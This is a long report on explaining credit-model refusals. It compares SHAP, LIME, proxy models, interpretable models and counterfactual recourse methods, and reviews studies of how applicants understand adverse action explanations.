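Some reasons are more dependable than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept similar ranks, while the ranks of other features varied a lot. The study recommends that lenders check features with unstable ranks more closely before using them in explanations to customers. On a notice with four reasons, the first may be dependable, while the third and fourth may have ranked only slightly above several other features.

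Instability also gets worse when defaults are rare. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) reports that Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) found this for LIME and SHAP in credit scoring. One likely reason is that the model has few defaulters to learn from. If 1% of 10,000 borrowers default, the training data contain only 100 defaulters, and perhaps three of them have both a recent bankruptcy and a credit card near its limit. Leaving out one of the three could noticeably change how the model treats that combination, with almost no change in its overall accuracy.

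A lender whose customers rarely default should therefore take particular care. It can retrain the model on several random samples of its data, explain the same refusals each time, and count how often the leading reasons change.

### When faithfulness tests contradict each other

Measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model may not settle these disagreements, because the result can depend on the test. Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which three established tests of faithfulness each rank a different explanation first.

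Suppose a lending model with four features gives an applicant 20 risk points and the reference profile zero. Resetting the applicant's features to their reference values one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. Three explanations assign different contributions to the features, and each lists the two features with the largest contributions as the reasons for refusal.

| Explanation | Contributions of features 1 to 4 | Reasons given | Error on single changes (lower is better) | Fall after resetting the stated reasons (higher is better) | Fall after resetting everything else (lower is better) |
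|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 14 | 19 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | **13** |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | **19** | 14 |

The first test, infidelity, compares each contribution with the effect of resetting that feature alone, then averages the squared errors. Explanation A does best because its contributions match every effect. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when both stated reasons are reset. Explanation C does best because resetting features 3 and 4 leaves the applicant with only 1 point. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the stated reasons remain. Explanation B does best because features 2 and 3 alone keep the score at 7.

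All three tests measure what they are supposed to, but their results conflict because each checks a different claim about the model. A list of reasons could mean that the refusal depended on the listed features, or that those features were enough to cause it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which claim is meant, so the lender has to justify its choice of test by the notice's purpose.

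If the notice is mainly meant to help people find errors in their records, resetting the stated reasons seems the most relevant test, because it measures how much the score would improve if those entries were wrong. Blattner and Spiess's perturbation test is similar. Their nearest-neighbour test is closer to a test of sufficiency, because it keeps the stated features and lets the others vary. This difference may partly explain why, on the logistic regression, LIME performed best on one test but not the other.

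A lender should choose its test before it sees the results. Otherwise it could simply pick one that its existing method happens to pass.

### Why a proxy model gives the wrong reasons

FinRegLab advises against taking reasons from a proxy, a simpler second model that some lenders have used in place of the real one to explain decisions. Even a proxy that usually reaches the same decisions as the real model can give inaccurate reasons to the people who need them.

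Suppose the complex model refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the proxy makes the same decision for 950 of the 1,000. Despite this high overall agreement, if 40 of the 50 disagreements are people whom only the complex model refused, a fifth of the refused applicants will get their reasons from a model that would have approved them. The proxy may also refuse the other 160 for different reasons, such as late payments where the complex model relied on card use.

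Lumadjeng and colleagues show that a simplified model can predict defaults as well as the original but rank customers differently. They simplified an equation that predicted credit-card default into a rule that kept only the direction of each remaining feature's effect. The rule was as accurate as the equation, but it put roughly one in eight pairs of customers in the opposite order. A lender that made its decisions with the rule could use it to give the true reasons for them, but the rule would be an unreliable guide to decisions made with the original equation.

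LIME has a milder version of this problem, because it fits a small proxy model around each applicant. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the proxy typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the lending model's scores near the applicant.

Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) rejects LIME because LIME only approximates the lender's model. Zest AI sells machine-learning models to lenders and explains them with Shapley-based methods, so it has a commercial interest in distinguishing those methods from approximations. But the distinction is sound, because baseline and interventional Shapley values come from the scores of the lender's own model. They therefore describe that model, although they also depend on the reference group.

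### The argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones, partly because the explanations can be inaccurate. An explanation simple enough to read has to leave out some of what a complex model does, so it can mislead people. If the explanation described the model perfectly, the lender could use it to make the decisions and discard the original model.

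Rudin also disputes that black boxes are usually needed. Koklev (2025) reports in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that a later survey by Rudin and colleagues reviews several cases in which interpretable models matched or beat black boxes when developers made good use of expert knowledge. Koklev adds that this research doesn't focus on credit.

In FICO's 2018 competition on explainable credit models, Rudin's team entered a model that people could read directly, instead of a black box with explanations added afterwards. The model scored each group of related features and combined the scores into an overall risk estimate. The dataset had only 23 features, so the competition couldn't show whether the approach would work as well with hundreds.

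The best-known modern design for an interpretable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft researchers developed. Its score is a sum of separate curves:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here *b* is a constant and each *f* is a curve for one feature. A scorecard has the same structure, but its developers usually choose the bands by hand, while an EBM learns the shape of each curve from the data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the training. The software fits a small tree to one feature, updates the remaining errors, then repeats this for each of the other features, cycling through them all many times. Each step is small, so the order of the features hardly matters.

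An EBM can also include terms for selected pairs of features. An EBM that perfectly learned the invented model from earlier sections would show the extra point for the combination separately from the effects of utilization and late payments. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls explanations like this exact, because the lender reads them directly from the model instead of estimating them.

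### What simpler models cost in accuracy

How much accuracy a lender loses depends heavily on which simple model it chooses. In Blattner and Spiess's study, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and XGBoost had 0.871, so XGBoost would correctly rank about five more of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The difference is substantial, but the logistic regression also used far fewer features.

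Less drastic simplification reduced predictive performance less. The companies in the study supplied six models of their own, with AUCs from 0.844 to 0.871. One was a 20-feature model designed to be more transparent, and another was an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints. The study doesn't report which score belongs to which model, but even the lowest was well above the logistic regression's.

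*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites a 2023 test by Dessain and colleagues in which EBMs performed about as well as gradient-boosted models such as XGBoost.

Koklev provides the most detailed evidence on monotonic constraints. Koklev trained models on each of five public datasets using three gradient-boosting libraries, with and without constraints. The constraints applied only to features whose direction of effect is widely accepted. The table shows the average relative loss across the libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so it also reflects whether the probabilities are realistic.

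| Dataset | Features constrained | Cases in the test | Loss of AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3 of 8 | 225,277 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 6 of 10 | 45,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 9,000 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 3,151 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

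The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The loss for Taiwanese credit cards was also modest: a 1.1% loss would reduce an AUC of 0.780 to about 0.771. The German results are too uncertain to show any loss. The Polish models did much worse, especially at predicting realistic probabilities, but they predicted company failures from dozens of financial ratios, which is very different from consumer lending.

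These results are encouraging for lenders, as was the Wells Fargo simulation in which constraints did no harm. But none of the consumer datasets has more than 23 features, and Koklev left most features unconstrained in three of the five. Constraints could do more harm in a model with hundreds of overlapping features.

Monotonic constraints also don't make a model interpretable by themselves. The invented model already satisfies them, because more utilization or more late payments never lowers the predicted risk, but the lender still has to decide how to divide the extra point between the two features. The constraints help mainly with the wording of reasons.

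### Interpretable models that nobody can read

A model can be fully open to inspection and still be too long to follow. Lumadjeng and colleagues trained an interpretable model to predict loan default, and the result was a single equation that multiplied 42 features, each raised to its own power. They then simplified it in stages and tested each version as a standalone model. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model flags real defaulters without flagging many other people. On these data, random guessing would score about 0.10.

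| Version of the loan model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full equation with 42 features | 0.886 |
| Shortened equation, about seven features | 0.885 |
| Rule that keeps only the direction of each effect | 0.642 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 |
| Count of warning signs | 0.300 |

Removing about 35 features barely reduced performance, which suggests that some long models include many features they don't need. The scorecard performed badly, but it was much cruder than a lender's. It split each feature only once, usually at the median, while a real scorecard has several bands for each feature and weights chosen to fit them.

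The short version's main features include the total interest received and the time since the last payment, which a lender can't know when someone applies. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about credit decisions. An underwriter would spot these features at once in a list of seven but might easily miss them among 42, so a readable model can help a lender catch leaked data before launch.

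The team also asked 34 finance professionals and AI researchers to assess different versions of this loan model and a fraud model. The participants found all the simplified rules easier to understand than the shortened equations. But the finance professionals mostly preferred the rule with directions, while the AI researchers mostly preferred points or counts, so no single format was the most readable for everyone.

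### The vendors' reply

Zest AI argues that the contrast between interpretable and complex models is misleading. Lenders use software to work out refusal reasons even for simple models, and nobody can predict a decision just by looking at a formula with several dozen features. To judge how much a feature matters, an analyst needs to know how it varies as well as its weight, because a large weight may hardly matter if nearly all applicants have the same value for that feature.

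These points are correct. Even with the invented scorecard, the lender had to choose a comparison before it could rank the reasons.

The company's claims about accuracy are weaker. It says that choosing a more interpretable model almost always means giving up significant accuracy. That fits the comparison between logistic regression and XGBoost, but not the results for EBMs or for monotonic constraints on large consumer datasets. It also says that switching to more accurate models has often raised approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants by 40% without increasing defaults. This figure comes from the company's own work with lenders, and the company doesn't publish the underlying data. Blattner and Spiess also found smaller disparities with the complex models than with logistic regression, but they didn't set out to test inherently interpretable models.

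Zest AI took part in Blattner and Spiess's experiment and cites it as support for Shapley-based methods. The company correctly notes that the best SHAP tool let through only 3% of neighbours on both simple and complex models. It also says that no other approach did better, but this omits the perturbation test on the logistic regression, where LIME came first.

The company also ran a substitution test, like the one FinRegLab describes, on one of its own lending models. The score improved by an average of 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, and the reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. These results suggest that the stated reasons mattered. However, the company gives no results for reasons that the notices left out, so it isn't clear that the stated reasons were the most important ones.

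Zest AI attributes the push for interpretable models partly to established companies in the industry. Some of those companies sell traditional scores and have a commercial interest of their own.

### What stays hard to explain in a simple model

Correlated features can make even a logistic regression misleading. Suppose a model has two measures of late payment that are almost always equal. If each has a weight of 0.4, an applicant with three late payments on both measures gets 1.2 points from each. If the weights are 1.2 and −0.4, the same applicant gets 3.6 points from the first and loses 1.2 on the second. The total is 2.4 either way, and the two models make nearly identical predictions.

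The second model is as easy to read as the first, but it appears to reward people for paying late. A notice that ranks each feature separately would also place late payment higher under the second model, since 3.6 points would outrank many reasons that 1.2 points would not. The lender can avoid both problems by adding the two contributions together under one reason code or by dropping one of the measures.

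Pairs of features are hard to report with an EBM too. The lender can see in the model that high utilization and repeated late payments together add 1 point, but a notice usually lists factors one at a time. The lender has to divide the point between two reasons, count it under one of them, or write a reason that mentions both. If several pairs share a feature, that choice can change which reasons the notice lists.

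A lender choosing a new model could sensibly build the best interpretable version first, then measure how much accuracy a more complex one adds on recent applicants. If the gain is negligible, the interpretable model is the better choice, because the lender can read each feature's contribution directly and validators can inspect every curve. If the gain is large, the lender has a reason to take on the extra work of testing post hoc explanations, including how stable they are for applicants near the cutoff.

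## What an applicant would have to change to be approved

Accurate reasons for a refusal don't necessarily tell the applicant how to be approved next time. The invented applicant from earlier sections, with 90% utilization and three late payments, scores 7.0 points, and the lender refuses anyone above 3.0. When the applicant is compared with a barely approved profile, late payments are the leading reason for the refusal. Yet with no late payments, the applicant would still score 3.6 and be refused. Cutting utilization to 15% would bring the score to exactly 3.0, just low enough for approval, even with all three late payments on file.

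The principal reason for a refusal may therefore not be the most effective thing to change. To plan a new application, the applicant needs to know which changes would lower the score enough for approval.

### The smallest change that crosses the cutoff

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the applicant's features that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using these explanations for automated decisions, without describing how the model works internally. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

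To find such a statement, software keeps the model fixed and varies the applicant's data. It looks for the altered profile *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ ( *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ )² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f* is the model's score, *y*′ is the score the applicant needs, and *d* is the distance between the two profiles. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real data. The software raises λ in steps until the score is close enough to the target.

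Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the median. Dividing by it puts percentage points of utilization and numbers of late payments on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

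The invented applicant has four ways to get just under the cutoff. The last two columns give the distance for two lenders whose applicants' utilization varies by different amounts. The deviation for late payments is 1 for both lenders.

| Late payments | Highest utilization the lender accepts | Distance if the deviation of utilization is 15 points | Distance if it is 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
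| 3 | 15% | 5.0 | **3.0** |
| 2 | 35% | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 75% | **4.0** | 3.6 |

The first lender would tell the applicant to get rid of all three late payments and trim the card balance. The second would tell the applicant to cut the balance drastically and wouldn't mention late payments. Both use the same model, and neither distance measures how hard the change would be for this person. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income based on one lender's data and $10,000 based on another's. The formula also fails if more than half of all applicants have no late payments, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the software can't divide by it.

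An unrestricted search can also suggest impossible changes. When Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted law students' grades, it assigned fractional and negative values to race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. They then restricted race to those two values. According to the resulting explanations, Black students would have had an average predicted score if their test results had been different and they had been white, which showed that the model used race. But the researchers caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

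### Changes that are open to the applicant

Recourse is an applicant's ability to obtain approval by actions that person can really take. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built this condition into the search:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *a* is a set of changes and *A*(*x*) contains only the changes available to this applicant. For example, nobody can change their age, people can gain a degree but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number. For linear models such as logistic regression, the software either finds the easiest set of changes or proves that none exists. The proof is useful because an ordinary search that finds nothing may have missed a solution.

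To measure how much a refused applicant would have to change, Ustun and colleagues counted how many percentiles the person would have to move on the feature that changes most. They trained nine logistic regressions on data from 30,000 credit-card customers, each with a different penalty for using many features. The models were about equally accurate, but as the penalty increased, the median change required rose from 20 percentiles to 39, and some people lost any route to approval. The main obstacle was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could record only recent defaults instead, so that people could eventually recover from one.

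The training data can also make recourse harder. In a second experiment, the team trained one model on borrowers of all ages and another only on those aged 35 and over, then set both to approve 10% of people. To be approved, the median young adult had to move 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

Limiting the search to possible changes doesn't guarantee good advice. One suggestion for a 28-year-old with no payments 60 to 89 days late included making one payment that late. The model evidently counted that kind of lateness in an applicant's favor, probably because it overlapped with other measures of late payment. A lender should treat a suggestion like this as a sign of a fault in the model and fix the fault before advising anyone.

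### When one action changes several features

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They defend this partly on the grounds that applicants can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, where a single entry can be wrong while everything else is right. The defence is weaker when an applicant wants to plan ahead, since most actions a person can take affect more than one feature.

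Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore moved from changes in feature values to interventions, which are actions whose consequences also count. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, write the result of an action as

*x*′ = *x* + *v* + *z*(*v*)

where *v* is the change the person makes directly and *z*(*v*) contains the changes that follow from it.

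Suppose the invented applicant's late payments happened 5, 9 and 10 months ago. The applicant now sets up an automatic payment that lowers utilization by 9 percentage points a month and prevents any more late payments. After four months, utilization is 54% and two of the late payments are more than a year old, so they no longer count. The score is 2.16 + 0.8 = 2.96, and the lender approves the application. Someone who took the original advice literally and waited for utilization to reach 15% would apply five months later than necessary.

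Side effects can also cancel out an improvement. Suppose another applicant owes $4,500 on each of two cards with $5,000 limits, pays one off and closes it. That person has repaid half the debt, but utilization is still 90% because the total credit limit has also halved. Keeping the empty card open would have lowered utilization to 45%.

Accurate causal advice requires knowledge that lenders often don't have, such as whether people who pay down a card usually borrow elsewhere. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, take a probabilistic approach to this problem. But some side effects, like those in both examples above, come from simple arithmetic or the passage of time, and a lender could include those without causal research.

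### Looking for a path to approval within a year

Blattner and Spiess tested how well existing tools can find such a path. They took the 3,000 refused credit-card applicants from their adverse-action experiment and asked technology companies for changes, ideally no more than four per person, that would get each applicant approved within 12 months.

The researchers told the companies which features could change in a year and in which direction. A credit history, for example, can get longer but not shorter. They also gave the companies the range of changes seen in real people's files over 12 months. They didn't say which features tend to change together, or how the typical change depends on the starting value, although a 10% change in a $100 debt is very different from one in a $100,000 debt.

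The companies used five methods. One took the four changeable features with the largest SHAP values and moved them all by equal steps until the model approved the applicant. Another tried different changes to the top six features. A third looked for a cluster of approved people whose profile seemed most attainable and compared the applicant with them. The remaining two used automated searches, one of them a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines promising solutions.

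| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved, average | Best tool | Worst tool | Changes beyond the range seen in real files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 100% | 6% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 100% | 28% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 98% | 7% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 73% | 16% | 43% |

On the complex models, the tools with the best results changed more features than any applicant could act on. The tool that got XGBoost to approve 98% of applicants changed an average of 235 features per person, and the best one on the larger neural network changed 538, though many of those features probably measure the same few things. On the logistic regression, one tool got every applicant approved with only four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a real file over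 a year.

The figures could be too pessimistic, because paying down one card would improve many related features at once. They could also be too optimistic. Blattner and Spiess point out that someone told to reduce card debt might do so by taking out a personal loan, which could undo much of the benefit. The researchers also didn't report separate results for people who had only just missed the cutoff, who probably had the best chance of a quick route to approval.

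The experiment also found that for 25% to 37% of applicants, depending on the model, the path to approval included none of the four features that the same company had named as reasons for the refusal. Different companies rarely agreed on a path either. On XGBoost, two companies' paths shared no features for 88% of applicants. This disagreement is less troubling than disagreement about reasons, because there can be several good ways to get approved.

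### How often the stated reasons offer a way forward

Cheon and colleagues measured the gap between reasons and remedies directly. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval:

μ*ⱼ* = (number of profiles in *Rⱼ* that the model approves) / (number of profiles in *Rⱼ*)

*Rⱼ* contains every profile the applicant could reach by changing feature *j*, including any side effects of that change. If the invented applicant's utilization can take any other whole percentage from 0 to 100, the lender would approve 16 of the 100 alternatives, so utilization scores 0.16. Late payments score zero because even having none would not be enough by itself for approval.

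The team trained models on three public credit datasets and gave each refused person the four features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. They then checked whether changing any one of those features could lead to approval.

| Dataset and model | No possible change works | One feature is enough | Several must change | SHAP lists with no responsive feature | LIME lists with no responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
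| Home-equity credit, logistic regression | 22% | 41% | 37% | 77% | 93% |
| Home-equity credit, XGBoost | 53% | 25% | 22% | 82% | 93% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 7% | 74% | 18% | 100% | 92% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 12% | 68% | 20% | 99% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 16% | 72% | 12% | 47% | 66% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 12% | 76% | 13% | 43% | 42% |

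The 77% in the first row overstates how badly SHAP did. Only 41% of those applicants had a responsive feature, meaning a single feature that could get them approved, so even a perfect method would have failed for the other 59%. SHAP named a responsive feature for 23% of applicants, a little over half of those who had one. It did much worse on German Credit, where people could change only 9 of the 36 features. Almost three-quarters of the people refused by the logistic regression on that dataset had a responsive feature, but SHAP didn't name one for any of them.

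On the home-equity data, leaving out features that nobody can change reduced the share of unhelpful SHAP lists for logistic regression only from 77% to 70%. A card balance can be changed in principle, but a particular applicant may not be able to change it enough to get approved.

Even a responsive feature can be poor guidance if the notice doesn't specify how much to change it. In a version of the experiment with more detailed data, the XGBoost model would approve one applicant with 99% utilization if they lowered it to 66%, but not if they lowered it to 55%. It would approve another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, only if their income *fell* by at least $581. Monotonic constraints on the model would prevent both results.

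Cheon and colleagues suggest choosing the features on a notice by responsiveness, and withholding the usual explanation from people whom no change could help. A US lender can't do that, because it must give the principal reasons even when the applicant can't act on them. This rule is also sensible because, as Barocas and colleagues warn, naming only the easiest changes could hide that a decision depended mostly on something fixed, such as race. A lender would do better to give the principal reasons and add a workable change where one exists, clearly labelled as advice.

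### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind both counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons. One is that different features can be compared using the distribution of the training data. The two lenders in the first table illustrate this assumption.

A change in a feature may not correspond to a clear action. An applicant told to increase their income could find a better-paid job, but that would reset their length of employment, which the lender may also use. If they wait for a raise instead, both features improve, and they may need less extra income than the explanation stated. An explanation that mentions only income leaves out this difference. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that the applicant should leave alone, or asking for a slightly larger change to allow for unintended changes in other features.

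Explanations also tend to leave out how a change would affect the rest of the applicant's life. Staying in a job may be good for a credit score but a bad idea for someone who needs another employer's health insurance. The lender usually doesn't know about such circumstances. It could collect more personal data to give better advice, but many applicants would reasonably see that as an invasion of privacy.

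The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds consistently as a feature improves, and gives only a yes or a no. In practice, lenders also set interest rates. The smallest change that leads to approval may lead to an expensive loan, while a cheaper loan might require quite different changes. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to show could steer applicants towards its most profitable product. Applicants would be better protected if the lender had to state the interest rate they would get by following its advice.

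### When the lender updates the model

The smallest sufficient change leaves the applicant right at the cutoff, so a slight update to the model can lead to another refusal. Suppose the invented applicant gets utilization down to 15%, but the lender has meanwhile retrained its model and each late payment now adds 0.85 points instead of 0.8. The new score is 3.15, and the lender refuses the application again.

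Other applicants can cause the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers settings with a limited number of places, where the threshold can rise as people follow their advice and reapply. This could happen at a lender that always approves the safest 80% of applicants, but not at one with a fixed cutoff. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) deals with models retrained on data from people who followed the advice. It calls a method of advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted after they followed the advice.

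The usual solution is to ask for a larger change. At 10% utilization, the invented applicant would score 2.95 under the new model and get the card. But Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found drawbacks when they tested three methods of producing robust advice on 39 datasets, using logistic regression and small neural networks. Advice that survived more updates tended to push people towards the profiles most common among those with good outcomes, which are often those of the majority group. Across most datasets, the required change grew more for groups that already had higher refusal rates or had to change more to be approved. With some methods, it kept growing even after the advice had become as reliable as it could get.

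Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the burden. Several new models are often about equally accurate, so the lender can train *k* of them and use the one that honours the most past advice. If one applicant's advice has a probability *p* of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the probability that at least one of *k* models honours it is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5%. The formula overstates what a lender can achieve for everyone, because the lender must use one model for all applicants, and whose advice holds up may vary from model to model. In the experiments, choosing among 10 models still increased the share of advice that held up, and choosing among 100 increased it further. The gains were largest where about half the advice would have held up anyway.

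The old and new data in these tests came from the same population, so the tests don't show what would happen in a recession. They also didn't include gradient-boosted trees. A simpler safeguard, which Barocas and colleagues attribute to Wachter and colleagues, is to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model changes. A lender would probably want to set a time limit on this promise, since it would otherwise carry the risk of an economic downturn for years.

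### Gaming and honest improvement

Lenders also worry that applicants will game the model by improving their features without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the credit bureau records card balances once a month. An applicant could borrow from a relative to pay off the card just before the balance is recorded, then run it up again to repay the relative. Recorded utilization would fall, but the applicant would owe as much as before. Barocas and colleagues see gaming as another case of the gap between features and actions, because the applicant changes the feature in a way other than the one the lender had in mind.

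How much gaming matters depends on how many applicants do it. Suppose a lender can accept a 10% default rate among applicants who return after following its advice. Those who paid down their debts default 5% of the time, and those who only moved money around default 20% of the time. The lender can then keep giving the advice as long as no more than a third of the returning applicants only moved money around. If more do, a retrained model will give less weight to low credit utilization, which also hurts the applicants who paid down their debts.

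Keeping the features secret is a crude defence against gaming, since it also stops honest applicants from improving. Using only features that applicants can't change would prevent gaming but leave them without recourse. A better approach is to choose features that are hard to fake but possible to improve. For instance, average utilization over six months is much harder to manipulate than the balance on a single day, but it still falls when someone steadily repays their debts.

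Ustun and colleagues suggest a way to check for this before a model is used. The lender calculates the easiest way for an applicant to get approved by changing only features that affect their ability to repay, such as income. It then repeats the calculation with easily manipulated features included, such as a social media profile. If approval becomes much easier, the model rewards gaming, and the lender should change the model's features before advising applicants on how to improve them.

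## What applicants understand from explanations and do with them

Accurate reasons and workable advice do not help an applicant who misreads the lender's letter or never finishes it. Researchers have tested explanations of loan decisions on thousands of people, but nearly all the participants were imagining a refusal or reading about someone else's. Some studies measure whether people understand a decision or think it is fair, and others measure whether they notice a mistake or change their behaviour. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

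### Understanding the decision

The largest experiment comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to put themselves in the place of five fictional credit applicants. An algorithm had accepted one and refused the other four. Each participant saw one of four types of explanation, chosen at random:

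- a data list, with every item the algorithm could have used, where it came from and the average for past applicants
- a factor list, with only the items the algorithm considered, how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt
- a combined version, which added sources and averages to the factor list
- the combined version plus the exact decision rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept"

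Participants then answered questions about an application that the algorithm had correctly refused. With the data list, 67% identified the most important factor, compared with 83% to 85% for the other versions. This gap is unsurprising because the data list didn't show how important each factor was. Participants found a question about the algorithm's basic role much harder. The right answer was that it flagged risky profiles for a person to review, which only 46% chose with the data list and 34% with the decision rule.

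In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who evaluated loan applications with an AI system's help reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. They were doing a lender's job, however, and an applicant might find the same explanation more useful. Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion from a counterfactual they think they understand. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that people may assume that similar applicants would get similar advice, or that a bigger improvement would work at least as well, but neither has to be true of a complex model.

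Some researchers ask people which explanation they prefer. Preference is easier to measure than understanding. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) studied statements about changes that would *not* have altered the decision. In one example, a refused applicant learns that cutting the loan from $14,318 to $1,397 wouldn't have helped. A longer version adds "because your Age is 57". People preferred explanations with this kind of added reason, but this doesn't show they could use the information correctly.

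No published study appears to have tested whether refused applicants understand a real US adverse action notice. The FCA's participants saw tables with the applicant's figures filled in and earned money for correct answers. Someone who receives four short phrases in a letter could easily do worse.

### Judging whether the decision was fair

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) showed 397 people recruited online a case in which a stranger was refused a home loan. They randomly assigned participants to groups, and each successive group saw everything the previous group saw plus one more item of information about the refusal. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they had adequate information about the decision (informational fairness) and whether the system was trustworthy.

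| Information about the refusal | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Plus the factors and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Plus a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Plus three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Scores for informational fairness rose by about one point and for trustworthiness by half a point from the group given the least information to the group given the most. The list of factors alone made no significant difference to either score. That comparison is confounded, though, because the group given the least information also wasn't told that a computer had made the decision.

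The comments help explain why a bare list of factors had so little effect. Participants wanted to know whether each factor had helped or hurt, and one complained of not knowing whether being married was "a good or bad thing". US notices can leave out the same information. Many participants also objected to the use of gender, and some of them felt better when they learned that it ranked last. The low ranking was little reason for reassurance, because a model can produce a large gap between men and women through other features.

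The style of explanation seems to matter less when people see only one. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles: the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the result, the most similar past case, and statistics about people in the same demographic groups. In an online experiment, 325 people each saw a single style or no explanation for fictional decisions about loans, car insurance and other matters. Style generally had no significant effect on ratings of fairness, though for loans it had a weak effect on whether the process seemed fair.

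When another 65 people saw all four styles for the same applicant, the differences became clear. They rated decisions explained by a similar past case as less fair than those explained by possible changes. In interviews with 19 people, some objected to judging one person by another's behaviour, while others approved of a refusal if it came with an alternative, such as borrowing less. Real applicants usually see one lender's explanation at a time, so the larger experiment is probably the better guide, though only a quarter of its participants had ever applied for a loan.

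In early testing, Binns and colleagues found that people generally ignored the explanations until these appeared in dialog boxes. Applicants may similarly overlook reasons that a lender places in the middle of a long letter.

### Noticing a mistake

Three of the four refusals in the FCA experiment were wrong, and the researchers warned participants that errors were possible. In one case, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that wasn't in the applicant's profile. In another, it refused someone because of debt collection alone and ignored favourable information, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it didn't consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000. The table shows how many participants judged each case correctly.

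| Case | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factors ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| **All five cases** | **82%** | **79%** | **78%** | **75%** |

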